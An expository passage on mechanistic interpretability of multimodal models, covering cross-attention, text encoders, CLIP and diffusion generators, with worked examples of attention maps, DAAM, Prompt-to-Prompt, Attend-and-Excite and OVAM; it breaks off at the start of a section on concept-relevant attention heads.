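# Interpreting Multimodal Models Through Cross-Attention and Text Encoders

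## The models, their cross-attention layers and their text encoders

Multimodal models are neural networks that handle more than one kind of data, such as text together with images, video or sound. Some match pictures to captions, some produce pictures from written prompts, and some answer questions about pictures. Researchers interpreting these models have found two components especially useful, because both let them attach words to otherwise unlabelled numbers. *Cross-attention layers* bring information from one modality into another, for example from the words of a prompt into regions of an image. A *text encoder* is the network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) that the rest of the model uses.

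Most of this research belongs to mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the field's aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical criterion, which is that people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms for something useful, such as predicting or controlling its behaviour. Researchers split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then test the description. They can also start with a concept and search the network for whatever corresponds to it.

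### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

Nearly all these models use the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer works on tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Models commonly cut an image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and treat each patch as a token, as the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains. The model converts every token into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and adds information about the token's position.

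The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and all the updates so far, so a researcher can separate it into its parts and measure how much each component contributed.

Feed-forward layers process every token on its own. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. (The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each handling vectors of 64 numbers, in a stream 512 numbers wide.) For every token, a head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* by multiplying the token's vector by three learned matrices. It compares queries with keys to decide where to read, then copies a blend of the values. Stacked into matrices Q,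 K and V, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of query and key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that query, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The division by √d is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal.

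Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head does two separable jobs. Its queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from. Its value matrix, together with an output matrix that writes the result back to the residual stream, determines what it copies. Attention weights show only which tokens the head reads from.

### When image patches read words

In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. The original transformer, a translation system, also had cross-attention layers, whose queries came from the sentence it was writing and whose keys and values came from the sentence it was translating. An image generator can use cross-attention too, with queries from the image and keys and values from the text prompt. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, write the weights as a matrix M, in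 which M_ij is the weight that image position i gives to the value of word j. The formula is the same as in self-attention, but the matrix has one row per image position and one column per word.

A small case can be done by hand. Take the prompt "dog on grass" and an image with just two patches, the first covering the dog and the second mostly lawn with a paw in it. Queries and keys have four numbers each, so √d is 2. Suppose the learned matrices have produced the following:

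- Queries: patch 1 is (2, 0, 0, 0) and patch 2 is (1, 2, 0, 0).
- Keys: "dog" is (2, 0, 0, 0), "on" is (0, 0, 1, 0) and "grass" is (0, 2, 0, 0).

Patch 1 has dot products of 4, 0 and 0 with the three words, which become 2, 0 and 0 after the division. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, with a total of 9.39. Patch 2 has scores of 1, 0 and 2 after the division, with exponentials of 2.72, 1 and 7.39 and a total of 11.11. Dividing by the totals gives the weights:

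| | dog | on | grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Patch 2 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

Suppose the values are (10, 0) for "dog", (0, 0) for "on" and (0, 10) for "grass". Patch 1 receives 0.79 × (10, 0) + 0.11 × (0, 0) + 0.11 × (0, 10), or about (7.9, 1.1). Patch 2 receives about (2.4, 6.7). The head has therefore given the first patch mostly the value for "dog" and the second mostly the value for "grass".

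Each row sums to one, but the columns do not. A word's column, laid out over the picture, is that word's attention map. The word "on" has a key that matches neither patch and a value of zero, so it contributes nothing to either output. It still gets about a tenth of the weight, because softmax gives every word a positive weight. Without the division by √d, the weight on "dog" for patch 1 would have been 0.96 instead of 0.79.

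### Contrastive models

CLIP is the standard example of a contrastive model. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, neither of which contains cross-attention. The encoders interact only at the end, where each projects its output into a shared embedding space.

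One training step goes like this:

1. The image encoder and the text encoder each process a batch of N matching pairs, producing N image embeddings and N text embeddings.
2. The program scales every embedding to length 1 and takes the dot product of every image with every text. This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. It multiplies the N × N similarities by a learned factor and applies softmax along each row (which text belongs to this image?) and each column (which image belongs to this text?).
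4. The loss rewards high similarity for the N true pairs and low similarity for the N² − N false ones.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, so each step compared over a billion possible pairings. CLIP can classify images into categories it wasn't trained to recognise. A user embeds the category names as texts and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

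Many image generators borrowed this text encoder, so some of its details matter later. The base version is a 12-layer transformer with 8 heads per layer. Each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so it can hold information about earlier words as well as its own. In "dog on grass", the vector for "grass" may well hold something about the dog, but the vector for "dog" can hold nothing about the grass. The vector at a marker after the last word serves as the embedding of the whole text.

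### Image generators

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Training adds random noise to an image, in an amount set by a randomly chosen step number t, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step.

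*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, greatly reduced the compute this requires by moving the process into a compressed space. An autoencoder shrinks the image, the denoiser works on the small version, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Shrinking each side by a factor of 4 to 16 gave the best balance, since training was slow with less compression and the image lost too much information with more.

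The prompt enters through cross-attention. If φ(z) stands for the denoiser's vectors for the noisy image and τ(y) for the text encoder's output on prompt y, each cross-attention layer computes

Q = W_Q φ(z), K = W_K τ(y), V = W_V τ(y)

and applies the attention formula. The matrices differ from layer to layer, but τ(y) is the same in every layer and at every denoising step. In Stable Diffusion the text encoder is CLIP's, trained beforehand, and *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) places the cross-attention layers at resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8 positions per side. The finest attention maps therefore have 4,096 cells and the coarsest only 64. That limits what any map can show about small objects, however good the method that draws it.

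Newer generators have mostly dropped this design. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, put text and image tokens into one sequence and applied attention to the whole sequence. Text and image keep separate weights for everything else, so the model is in effect two transformers joined by a shared attention operation. In a training comparison, it clearly beat a transformer with ordinary cross-attention on validation loss, image quality and fit to the prompt. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that modern generators have since adopted joint attention, and writes the shared keys and values as K = [K_t; K_v] and V = [V_t; V_v], with text before image.

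This changes interpretation in two ways. First, words and patches now share the same total weight. Suppose that patch 1 in the example above also has a scaled score of 1 with each of the two patches. Its total rises from 9.39 to 14.83, and its weight on "dog" falls from 0.79 to 0.50, although neither the word nor the patch has changed. *Seg4Diff* (2025) sorts the weights into four groups by which modality attends to which, and only one group corresponds to the old cross-attention map. Second, the text embeddings now change from one transformer block to the next, which they do not in the older models, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) stresses. By the middle of the network, the vector in the "dog" position has been updated with information from the image as well as from the other words, so it is less safe to label it "dog".

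### Models that answer in text

Models that take an image and reply in text join an image encoder to a language model, usually in one of two ways.

The first is to put the image tokens directly into the language model's input. A small network converts each one to the width the language model uses, and the language model then treats image and text tokens alike. LLaVA and many of its successors work this way. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) explains that at each step, a single set of attention weights summing to one covers the system prompt, the image tokens, the question and the answer so far. As in a joint-attention transformer, a low weight on the image may only mean that there was a lot of text.

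The second is cross-attention, with the roles reversed from those in an image generator, where the queries come from image patches and the keys and values from words. Here the queries come from text and the keys and values from the image, so each row of the attention matrix holds one word's weights over the image. Flamingo, an early model of this kind, added such layers to a language model whose own weights stayed fixed. The OpenMOSS team's MOSS-VL, described in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), still uses this design. It has 48 layers, of which 12 are cross-attention layers and 36 handle only text. Patch tokens never enter the text sequence. The team wanted a model that can keep processing video while it generates text, and a new frame only adds keys and values to the store that the cross-attention layers read.

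*CASA* (2025) notes that a drawback of this kind of cross-attention is that the language model doesn't update the image embeddings, whereas it would if they were part of its input. For interpretability this is arguably an advantage, since the image embeddings stay fixed and all visual information enters through a few known layers. In MOSS-VL, one layer in four has cross-attention. Each of these layers also has a gate, a learned number that scales its output and starts training at zero. If the gate is still close to zero, a head could attend sharply to the right object and contribute almost nothing to the language model's activations.

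Image tokens do not always correspond to specific locations in the image. BLIP-2 compresses the image with a small transformer in which a few dozen learned queries (Vo gives 32 or 64 as typical) each gather information from all the patches. The language model receives only these summaries, so an attention weight on one of them must be traced back to patches before it can be shown on the image. MOSS-VL merges neighbouring patches in two-by-two blocks, which preserves their location.

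### Why these parts help

The vectors inside an ordinary image classifier aren't labeled, so to find out what one represents, a researcher would typically collect the images that make it large and guess what they share. Cross-attention removes some of the guessing because each of its weights links a word to an image position, so a researcher can tell which column of weights belongs to "dog" without training an extra network.

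The text encoder also helps with interpretation because it can produce a vector for any phrase, and the phrase serves as the vector's label. With a contrastive model, a researcher can embed "stripes", "a snowy scene" and ten thousand other phrases, then check which lie closest to a vector from the image encoder. However, training compares only the final embeddings, so researchers who compare phrases with vectors from the middle of the network need to explain why the comparison is still meaningful. Even the final embeddings of images and texts tend to sit in separate regions of the shared space, a problem known as the modality gap.

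Both aids share the weakness of making explanations very easy to produce. Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns can mislead and that a single head often responds to several unrelated things.

### Old methods and new ones

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) covers the same three families and sorts the methods by origin. Some come from research on language models, including linear probes (simple classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's internal vectors), the logit lens (which converts a vector from a middle layer into the model's output vocabulary), causal tracing, and sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite internal vectors as sums of a few learned features). Others were made for multimodal models, including text descriptions of internal embeddings and the analysis of cross-attention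 layers.

The line between the groups is somewhat blurred. Lin and colleagues also put gradient heat maps and the tracing of outputs to training examples in the second group, though they note in their summary that both came from work on vision models. The division is still useful because it separates the question of whether a tool that worked on text still works when half the tokens are image patches from the question of what only a second modality makes possible.

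On the first question, Lin and colleagues concluded that the core ideas carry over without much modification, though they often need careful tailoring to give real insight. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) disagreed, arguing that the assumptions behind mechanistic interpretability do not yet transfer because multimodal models combine encoders too different to have common units, and influence between modalities is too spread out to isolate in a circuit (a small subnetwork responsible for a task). Its demonstration used models that read graphs, where the logit lens failed because the graph inputs corresponded to no words in the vocabulary. This result justifies caution about the logit lens but is weaker evidence against the whole field, and later work partly counters the paper's broader conclusion. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied circuits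 in multimodal models, which Lin and colleagues had listed as an open problem a year earlier. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that sparse autoencoders have been widely applied to CLIP and that causal tracing has spread to video models.

### Interventions, faithfulness and mIoU

A *causal intervention* changes, removes or transplants a value inside the model and observes what happens to the output. In the worked example, we could test whether patch 2 depends on "grass" by deleting the word before the softmax. The remaining scores, 1 and 0, give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output moves from (2.4, 6.7) to (7.3, 0). This removes the grass component but also triples the dog component, because the softmax redistributes the weight of "grass" to the remaining words. Setting only the value of "grass" to zero leaves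 the weights unchanged and gives (2.4, 0). Both are reasonable ways to remove a word, but they test slightly different things.

Hertz and colleagues copied attention maps from one run of a real image generator into another. Between runs, they changed one word of the prompt, for instance turning a lemon cake into another kind of cake, and kept the same starting noise. Without the copied maps, the new picture had a completely different layout. When they copied the maps, the layout stayed the same and the cake changed. Copying the maps at every denoising step could preserve too much of the first picture. With maps from a picture of a bicycle, a prompt for a car still produced a bicycle.

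Interventions are the main way to test *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the output rather than just looking plausible. A much more common score, intersection over union, instead measures whether a highlighted region is in the right place. It divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover. If a dog occupies 4 patches and a method marks 6, of which 3 are correct, the overlap is 3, the total is 7, and the score is 0.43. If the same method scores 0.75 on the grass, the average over the two categories, or *mIoU*, is 0.59.

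A high mIoU is evidence that a map shows where the object is, which is useful in itself. But a map for "dog" could score close to 1 and still be unfaithful if scrambling the weights behind it did not change the generated dog.

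## Mapping each word of a prompt to regions of the image

In an image generator with cross-attention, every head makes a new attention map for every word at every denoising step. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, count 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1, so a run of 30 steps yields 3,840 maps for the word "dog" alone, in several sizes and often with different content. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined the maps by simply adding them all up, a method they called diffusion attentive attribution maps, or DAAM. Much of the later work on word maps either builds on DAAM or uses it as a baseline.

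### How DAAM builds a map

There are two more traditional ways to ask which pixels depend on a word, and Tang and colleagues rejected both. Gradient methods would need a separate backward pass through the network for every pixel across all the denoising steps. Perturbation methods change the input slightly and look for changes in the output, but in pilot experiments even minor changes gave a significantly different image, which leaves nothing to compare position by position. Attention weights are available from the normal run at almost no extra cost. The procedure is:

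1. Generate the image as usual, saving the cross-attention weights from every layer, head and denoising step.
2. Take the chosen word's column from each matrix and lay it out as a grid over the image.
3. Enlarge every grid to full image size with bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the grid's points.
4. Add up the enlarged grids, position by position, to get a heat map D.
5. If a yes-or-no mask is needed, keep each position [x, y] where D[x, y] ≥ τ · max D, for some threshold τ between 0 and 1.

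Suppose the image is a strip of four positions and the model has two layers, a fine one with four cells and a coarse one with two. For "dog", the fine layer has weights of 0.80, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05, and the coarse layer has 0.6 and 0.2. Copying each coarse cell over the two positions it covers (cruder than bicubic interpolation, but easier to follow) and adding the layers gives 1.40, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.25. With τ at 0.3, the cut-off is 0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42, and three positions count as dog. Raising τ to 0.4 moves the cut-off to 0.56 and leaves two positions, and raising it to 0.5 moves the cut-off to 0.70 and leaves only the first. The second position counts as dog at 0.4 only because it shares a coarse cell with the first.

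The cut-off depends on the word's own maximum, so every word gets a non-empty mask, even a comma. Heat maps usually have the same problem, because plotting software stretches each one to fill the colour scale. Tang and colleagues warn that the comma's map in one of their figures is weak in absolute terms, although it looks as vivid as the others.

### Tests against outlines and human judgement

To check the maps, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions in COCO, a standard dataset of captioned photographs with 80 labelled object categories. They generated another 100 from the same kind of captions with the nouns randomly swapped, to test whether the method still worked on unusual scenes. Two annotators outlined by hand the objects that each countable noun named. The table gives mIoU in per cent for nouns within COCO's 80 categories and for all nouns.

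| Method | Realistic, 80 categories | Realistic, all nouns | Swapped, 80 categories | Swapped, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, τ = 0.3 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.5 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 52.5 |
| Mask2Former (trained on COCO outlines) | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg (trained on outlines, takes text) | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
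| STEGO (trained without outlines) | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

DAAM did well for a method that was not trained to outline objects. Mask2Former beat it by about 20 points on the 80 categories, but its score dropped sharply outside them because it has no labels for anything else. CLIPSeg, which is given the words as DAAM is, beat DAAM in every column. The comparison with STEGO somewhat favors DAAM, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, because STEGO has to discover the categories itself.

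These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and later reruns show how much they depend on the test. Park and colleagues got 75.4 for DAAM with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts such as "photo of a monkey" and outlines from a segmentation model. *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues, 2024) reports 66.2 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on similarly plain prompts and only 48.4 on COCO captions. Among the classes listed separately in that paper, scores ranged from 83.0 for cats to 22.7 for people.

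Words like "running" have no clear outline in an image, so Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate the maps. They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, for 2,800 word-prompt pairs in all, and had three crowdworkers rate each map from "bad" to "excellent". They dropped a pair if any rater found the word too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives scored around "good", while those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair".

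The raters judged how plausible the maps were, and Tang and colleagues concede that one word's map could be mistaken for another's. A map for "quickly" that highlights a runner's feet would fit "running" equally well.

### Syntax, similar nouns and stray adjectives

Tang and colleagues then used the maps to study how a prompt's grammar relates to the image. They parsed 1,000 COCO prompts and, for about 8,000 pairs of grammatically linked words, measured how much the two words' masks overlapped. Pairs with no grammatical link already had an mIoU of 47.5, so a moderate overlap is very weak evidence of a grammatical link.

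On average, 76% of the mask for a verb's object lay inside the verb's mask, while only 46% of the verb's mask lay inside the object's. This may be because a verb such as "throwing" covers the thrower and the surroundings as well as the ball. For adjectives, 78% of the noun's mask lay inside the adjective's, and 62% of the adjective's lay inside the noun's. This is surprising, since one would expect the mask for "red" to sit within the mask for "apple". Two expressions for the same thing overlapped most, at 66.6.

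The masks of nouns joined by "and" overlapped by 38%, although the nouns should occupy separate regions. To find out why, Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra", half with two nouns from the same category and half with unrelated ones such as "a cake and a bus". Annotators found both objects in 52% of the images for similar nouns and 61% for unrelated ones. The masks overlapped about twice as much for similar nouns (46.7 against 22.9). Both objects also appeared less often when the masks overlapped more. They appeared in 72% to 78% of images when the overlap was 0.4 or less, depending on whether the nouns were similar, and in 10% to 36% when it was 0.6 or more.

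When the attention maps for two words overlap and one of the objects is missing from the image, the overlap could be a result of the missing object rather than its cause. If the model has drawn only a giraffe, the map for "zebra" may land on the giraffe because there is no zebra in the image.

The adjective experiment is harder to dismiss because it involved an intervention. Tang and colleagues fixed all the attention maps to those from "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden". The layout stayed the same, but the shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. Changing a car's colour likewise tinted the street behind it. The map for "rusty" had extended over the shed, so the replacement adjective was applied there too.

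Adjectives can also move a noun's map. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), a study of image generators repurposed to classify images, drew DAAM-style maps for the word "carrot" on pictures that contained both a carrot and an eggplant. The map covered the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot", but moved to the eggplant when it was "a purple carrot". This is probably because the text encoder can mix information from the preceding word into the vector for "carrot". A map labelled "carrot" shows which parts of the image match the vector in that word's position, and in the second prompt that vector matched the eggplant better than the carrot.

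### Why similar words get similar maps

Part of the overlap is there before the model has drawn anything, so a missing zebra cannot have caused it. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu, 2024) found that pairs of words with more similar text embeddings also had more similar attention maps, even at the first denoising step, when the image is still noise. The correlation weakened over later steps but did not disappear.

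The mathematics is short. At a position with query q, the weight on word i is proportional to exp(qᵀWk_i), where k_i is the word's text embedding and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose that the queries across the image follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and that the softmax total is about the same everywhere. Then the cosine similarity of two maps has a closed form in which everything cancels except the difference between the embeddings:

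cos(A_i, A_j) ≈ exp(−½ (k_i − k_j)ᵀ WᵀΣW (k_i − k_j))

Kim and colleagues prove this formula up to small error terms. The expression after the ½ is a squared distance between the two words that counts only the differences the head is sensitive to. The words' maps are identical at a squared distance of 0, and their similarity falls to 0.61 at 1 and 0.14 at 4. "Giraffe" and "zebra" have nearly identical keys, so they start out competing for the same places in the image.

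Ideally, words that belong together would at least have similar embeddings. In "a black car and a white clock", "white" should share a region with "clock", but "car" should not. Kim and colleagues found that the embeddings of an adjective and its noun were no more similar than those of the two nouns. The attention weights inside the text encoder did distinguish these pairs, but little of that information reached the encoder's output, perhaps because most of the attention went to the marker at the start of the text (an attention sink). Kim and colleagues therefore adjust the noisy image during generation until the similarities between the words' cross-attention maps match the text encoder's attention weights.

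*Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) reduces the overlap more directly, with a loss that pushes the maps of different objects apart at each denoising step. This makes the model more likely to draw everything in the prompt. The paper suggests that where two maps overlap, the word with the higher weights dominates and the weaker object disappears.

### Changing the maps during generation

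The clearest evidence that the maps do something comes from Prompt-to-Prompt, the editing method of Hertz and colleagues that produced the cake and bicycle pictures described earlier. It runs the original prompt and the edited prompt side by side from the same noise. At each step it computes both sets of maps, combines them according to the type of edit, and repeats the second prompt's step with the combined maps and that prompt's own values. There are three edits:

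- *Swapping a word* uses the original maps for the early steps and the new prompt's maps after a chosen step. Stopping early gives a car room to stop looking like a bicycle.
- *Adding a phrase* copies the maps for the words that both prompts share, and leaves the new words with their own. This can turn a photograph of a castle into a child's drawing of the same castle.
- *Reweighting* multiplies one word's map by a number between −2 and 2, which makes a ball more or less fluffy.

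Reweighting one word does not change the other words' weights, just as zeroing a value did not change them in the "dog on grass" example. Of the three edits, reweighting is therefore the cleanest test of what a single word contributes.

Hertz and colleagues also copied only the map for "butterfly", and the same butterfly appeared in a series of different scenes. Working with Google's Imagen, they concluded that cross-attention controls the layout. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) disagreed, at least for Stable Diffusion, in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*. When they copied cross-attention maps in every layer, a dog did not fully turn into a rabbit and a black car did not turn coral. Copying only the self-attention maps, which relate image positions to one another, in layers 4 to 14 kept the layout and let the edit succeed.

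They argue that a cross-attention map carries information about what the object is as well as where it goes. To test this, they trained small classifiers to guess the word from its map, with ten animals or ten colours to choose from. For the five animals they report in detail, accuracy averaged 93% to 98%. A map for "sheep" is shaped like a sheep, so this isn't very surprising. The colour results are stronger evidence, because accuracy was still 76% to 93% even though a red car and a green car have the same outline. The classifiers reached at most 19% on colours when they used self-attention maps instead.

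Liu and colleagues then tried the other words in "a red car". Some colours could be identified from the map for "car" (80% for orange, but only 16% for yellow), while almost nothing about the colour could be identified from the map for "a". This fits the one-way text encoder, in which a word's representation can include information only from that word and those before it, so "car" can include the colour but "a" can't. Copying the map of a word you didn't intend to edit can therefore carry over the old colour.

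*Attend-and-Excite* starts from missing objects. Nothing in softmax obliges every word to receive much attention somewhere. In "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the bowl may win everywhere. The method checks this at each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps:

1. Average the 16 × 16 maps over heads and layers, discard the start marker (which takes a large share whatever the prompt) and apply softmax to the remaining words.
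2. Smooth each subject's map, so that a single stray patch can't pass for an object.
3. Find the subject whose highest value is lowest. The loss is 1 minus that value.
4. Shift the noisy image slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and continue.

At steps 0, 10 and 20, the method repeats the shift until every subject's maximum reaches 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. Raising the threshold gradually avoids changing the noisy image so much that the result is incoherent. In a study, 65 people chose between images from four methods. For pairs of animals, they chose *Attend-and-Excite* in 91% of responses and plain Stable Diffusion in 2%. For the two kinds of prompt that included objects, they chose *Attend-and-Excite* in about 77% of responses.

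This is good evidence that attention can be used to influence whether an object appears, though it is less direct than the evidence from Prompt-to-Prompt. The method here changes the noisy image, which then changes the attention. Shifting the image to increase attention to "frog" may work by making some patch more frog-like, in which case the higher attention weight is partly a sign that a frog is forming.

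*Attend-and-Excite* also gives a reason to read DAAM maps with caution. When Stable Diffusion drew a cat but left out the frog, the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, and a reader couldn't tell from the map alone that it was meaningless.

### Maps for words outside the prompt

DAAM can only draw maps for words in the prompt. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues removed this limit with open-vocabulary attention maps, or OVAM. They generate an image from one prompt and save the queries from every layer and step. Then they run a second text through the text encoder, compute its keys, and match them with the saved queries. For an image generated from "monkey with hat walking", the map for "mouth" highlights the monkey's mouth. If the second text is the same as the prompt, the result is the DAAM map.

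If the word "mouth" wasn't used to generate an image, it can't have influenced the picture. Its OVAM map describes the image's internal vectors by showing which positions the model *would have* matched with that word.

The same setup makes it possible to search for a better key than the word itself. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues start with the embedding of a class name and adjust it by gradient descent until its map fits one annotated image, which takes less than a minute on one GPU. With these optimised embeddings, DAAM's mIoU rose from 66.2 to 79.7 on plain prompts and from 48.4 to 66.1 on COCO captions. The denoiser hadn't changed, so the extra information about location must have been in the queries all along, and the ordinary class names were just poor at picking it out. (Plain OVAM scored 70.4 and 58.2, but its whole advantage over DAAM came from post-processing, including a step that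 fits the mask to edges in the image. Without that, the scores were identical.)

The masks are accurate enough to help train segmentation networks. In three tests, adding about 13,500 generated images with OVAM masks to 5,000 real ones gave the same accuracy as training on 11,500 real images.

*BIASMAP* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2025) applied OVAM to social bias. Chakraborty and colleagues generated 100 faces for each of 20 professions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompts that didn't mention gender or race, and drew maps for the profession and for the word "gender" or "race". They kept the top part of each map and measured the overlap, which averaged 0.363 for gender and 0.414 for race. A debiasing method called FairDiffusion reduced the gap between the shares of men and women from 0.59 to 0.14, but the gender overlap rose slightly, to 0.393. They conclude that balanced outputs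 can hide biased representations. Their own method, which penalises the overlap during generation, reduced the gender overlap to 0.215 but the gap between men and women only to 0.48.

The two measures do diverge, but it isn't clear that the overlap measures bias. If each mask covers 30% of the image, as their threshold implies, two random masks would have an overlap of about 0.18. The images are also of faces, where a nurse's profession and gender are both visible on the same person, and in Tang and colleagues' data even unrelated words overlapped by 0.475. It would help a lot to have a control that compares the overlap between "nurse" and "gender" with the overlap between "nurse" and an unrelated word such as "weather". If the first is no higher than the second, it is little evidence of bias about nurses.

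### How layers, steps and thresholds change the map

DAAM adds up everything with equal weight. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested what happens with only some of the layers, and the differences are large (mIoU in per cent, with ordinary class names and post-processing):

| Layers used | Plain prompts | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 only | 40.2 | 26.2 |
| 32 × 32 only | 30.5 | 16.1 |
| 16 × 16 only | 71.5 | 57.0 |
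| All three | 70.4 | 58.2 |

The 16 × 16 layers provide nearly all of the mapping from words to regions, which is presumably why *Attend-and-Excite* uses only them. They are deep in the network, where the vectors relate more to objects than to texture. Tang and colleagues found that every resolution helped, but they only tried adding layers in order from one end or the other. The drawback of using only the 16 × 16 layers is that each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 512-pixel image.

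The best choice of steps depends on what the map is for. Both Tang and colleagues and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues got the best masks by using all the steps. But *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports that in Stable Diffusion 2.1, ignoring cross-attention after the first 10 steps made no difference to the final picture, whereas ignoring it at the start made a big difference. The later maps are sharper because by then there is an object to match, but they seem to have little effect on the result. DAAM therefore mixes weights that shaped the image with weights that only track it. That works well for making a mask, but the early steps are more useful for finding out how a word affected the image, even though their maps are blurrier.

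Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 usually give similar results and 0.5 is worse. In the rerun by Park and colleagues, they scored 74.9, 75.4 and 62.6 respectively. The best value also depends on the key, and OVAM's optimised embeddings used 0.8. A threshold relative to the maximum lets the size of the mask vary with the shape of the map. Chakraborty and colleagues instead keep a fixed share of positions, which makes masks comparable in size but marks the same area regardless of the object's size.

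### Step-by-step inspection and later versions

To avoid summing attention over steps, Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, built a viewer that keeps a separate DAAM map for each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They scale each map to sum to one and compute its entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the attention is spread out. A map spread evenly over 4,096 positions has an entropy of 8.3, and one spread evenly over 64 positions has 4.2. One curve shows the entropy at each step, and another shows how much the map changes between steps. For two words, the viewer also displays the smaller of their two weights at each position, which shows where their attention overlaps, and the difference between the weights.

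Across 60 prompts with 16 random seeds each, the maps moved a lot early in each run and then settled. In "a red apple on a wooden table", the map for "apple" stayed on the fruit, while the map for "table" spread across the surface below. The viewer divides each run into four phases, but Xiao and Legrady chose that number for convenience and don't claim that other models have the same phases. Only eight people tried the tool, so it's too early to say whether it helps users reach correct conclusions.

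Early maps can also help predict when an image will leave out something in the prompt. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) examined maps from step 5 in a Flux-type model, which uses joint attention. For a prompt about a child among building blocks, the map for the blocks was diffuse, and the finished image had no blocks. For a successful image of a woman with bananas on her hat, the maps were already compact at that step. If this pattern holds broadly, a system could abandon a bad image after a few steps.

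Other successors change what goes into the sum. Park and colleagues average only the heads most relevant to a concept, which raised the score from 75.4 to 77.7. *GRAF-VLA* (2026), a paper on explaining robot-control models, lists several more. I²AM extends the method to generators that take an image as input, DF-CAM reintroduces gradients, which DAAM avoided, and DF-RISE reintroduces perturbations.

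*How Do Instructions Shape Speech?* (2026) also applies the method to a speech generator that takes a written description of the speaking style. The procedure averages 600 attention matrices per recording and gives each word of the description a one-dimensional map of when in the recording that word received attention.

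## Finding the attention heads that respond to a visual concept

DAAM adds up the maps from all attention heads, treating the heads as interchangeable. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) investigates which heads respond to which kinds of content, such as animals, colours or materials. For each concept, it computes a *head relevance vector* with one number for every cross-attention head. A higher number means that the head is more strongly associated with the concept.

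### How the vectors are built

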